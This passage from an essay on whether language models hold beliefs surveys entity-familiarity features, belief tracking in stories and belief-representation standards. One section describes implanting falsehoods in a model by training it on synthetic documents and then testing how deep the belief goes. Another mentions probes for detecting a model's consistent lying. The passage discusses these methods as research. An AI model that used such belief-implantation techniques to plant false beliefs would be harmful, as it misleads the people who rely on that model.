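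Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film. It leaned towards yes even for names it didn't know, but changing the features shifted its answer a little. This is direct evidence that such an answer can be partly a report of an internal state, since it depends on one that also affects recall. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, obtained larger effects on refusal in the newer Gemma-4-12B. Adding or subtracting a single direction raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100% and cut those about unknown ones from 73% to zero.

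Researchers have to check that such a signal doesn't just reflect how a name looks. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares known and invented names in Polish models. Although the researchers had tried to match the lengths, the number of tokens in a name alone separated famous athletes from invented ones somewhat better than chance.

None of these features represents one person across several names. The known-name feature responds to both LeBron James and San Francisco, so it can't stand for either. It also seems to depend on whether the *name* is familiar, since "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature, though most readers would guess who was meant. Brzezinka's measurements hardly changed when the question around a name switched from Polish to English, but the name itself stayed the same. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) is more relevant because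 it tests whether a model identifies "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" as one team, and "Obama" as a name for either Barack or Michelle. The City 50337 experiment is closer to what the tester needs, because a fixed addition to the model's internal state sometimes made a code name work like "Paris".

### Keeping track of people in a story

A model also has to connect facts with the right people inside a single text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied this with very short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other is doing. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the process seems to run as follows:

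1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", beside that word's own mark.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks back for the drink stored with their marks and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. It looks back again, this time for the second drink, and retrieves the word "coffee".

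The evidence comes from transplanting internal states between stories. Prakash and colleagues wrote another version in which Carla came first and the drinks were different, so that the right answer was "tea". They copied the state at the last token from this version into the model while it processed the original. When they took the state from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word by then. The model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories, when they took the state from layers 34 to 52. That state evidently represented "first drink", and the first drink in the original was beer. They ran each experiment on 80 stories.

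These marks are a little like standard names, since each belongs to one character whatever that character is called. If the story also referred to Carla as "the waitress", both expressions could in principle lead to one mark. But the main experiments gave each character a single name, so they didn't test this. In any case, the marks are only good for one text. "Second character" is Carla in this story and somebody else in the next, so it cannot hold what a model learned in training about a real person. (The beliefs in the story are Carla's, too, and not the model's.)

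### Implanted facts

Beliefs from training are easier to study if the researcher decides what the training teaches. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that treated a falsehood as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One falsehood was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then measured how closely the new belief resembled ordinary knowledge, which they call belief depth.

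The researchers first checked whether the falsehood affected related tasks. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking it to answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the belief for four turns. Except with the most absurd falsehoods, the model usually used the falsehood in the related tasks and maintained it when challenged. A model that had not been trained on the falsehood, only instructed to accept it, also used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

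The absurd falsehoods gave mixed results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As with Pierre, the model's answer depended on how the question came up, though here the object had the same name throughout.

Slocum and colleagues searched a smaller model's internal states for a direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one that worked for most of the falsehoods, but it failed for all those about events after the model's original training data ended and for three of the five about events shortly before then. Its success on the others doesn't show that the model disbelieved them, because the artificial documents used to implant the falsehoods also differed from ordinary text in style.

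One of their falsehoods is about the golfer Dustin Johnson, who supposedly rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. The depth tests vary the task and the pressure, but the question here is whether the belief survives a change in how Johnson is named or described. A tester could ask whether the winner of the 2020 Masters joined LIV, provided the training documents never mentioned that win. The same kind of training would suit the test in which a model learns that Jack Back owns a lighthouse and is then asked whether David Guetta does.

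### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Their main example of a measurement method is a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal state to predict whether the model takes a sentence to be true.

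Accuracy means that the beliefs a probe finds are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Coherence means that the beliefs are reasonably consistent with one another and don't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Uniformity means that the same method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use means that the model uses the state to produce its output. For example, if a researcher alters the state so that the model treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

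Meeting one condition is not enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had probably detected something that merely accompanied truth in the original sentences. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true.

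How the coherence condition applies to two names for one person depends on whether sentences that differ only in those names have the same meaning, and philosophers disagree about that. If "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" have the same meaning, a model that accepts only one of them fails the condition to some extent, but so does Pierre, who certainly has beliefs about London. If their meanings differ, the model can accept one and reject the other without failing the condition. Herrmann and Levinstein set the question of reference aside because they are interested in states that represent truth and guide output.

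### What internal evidence is checked against

Part of their reason for looking inside models is that outputs are a poor basis for measuring belief, since a model can't collect the winnings from its bets. This reason is weaker now that Smolin and Wilder have shown that one number can predict a capable model's answers and decisions well. Internal evidence also depends on behaviour, because researchers use behaviour to calibrate it. Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by the model's own answers before they looked for features. They acknowledge that they would have classed a person as known if the model had guessed two facts about him from his name. Researchers also rely on behaviour when they test whether a model uses an internal state, because they change the state and then look at the outputs.

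Internal evidence can still be useful. A doctor can develop a blood test on patients whose symptoms make the diagnosis clear, then use it on people who have no symptoms. In the same way, a probe calibrated on easy cases might detect a lie that a model kept up so consistently that its answers didn't reveal it. But the internal state it detects has to mean the same thing in the new cases, as the uniformity condition requires. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence that it may not, since the direction that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

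The comparison with the blood test fails when we ask which object a belief is about. The doctor starts with patients whose diagnosis is certain, but a probe would give the same reading for our model and for its duplicate on Twin Earth, where "Pelé" names a different man. The tester can use the model's internal states to find out whether "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" lead to the same record. She alters the record she reaches through one name, then asks a question using the other. She still needs the history of the names to find out which man the record is about.
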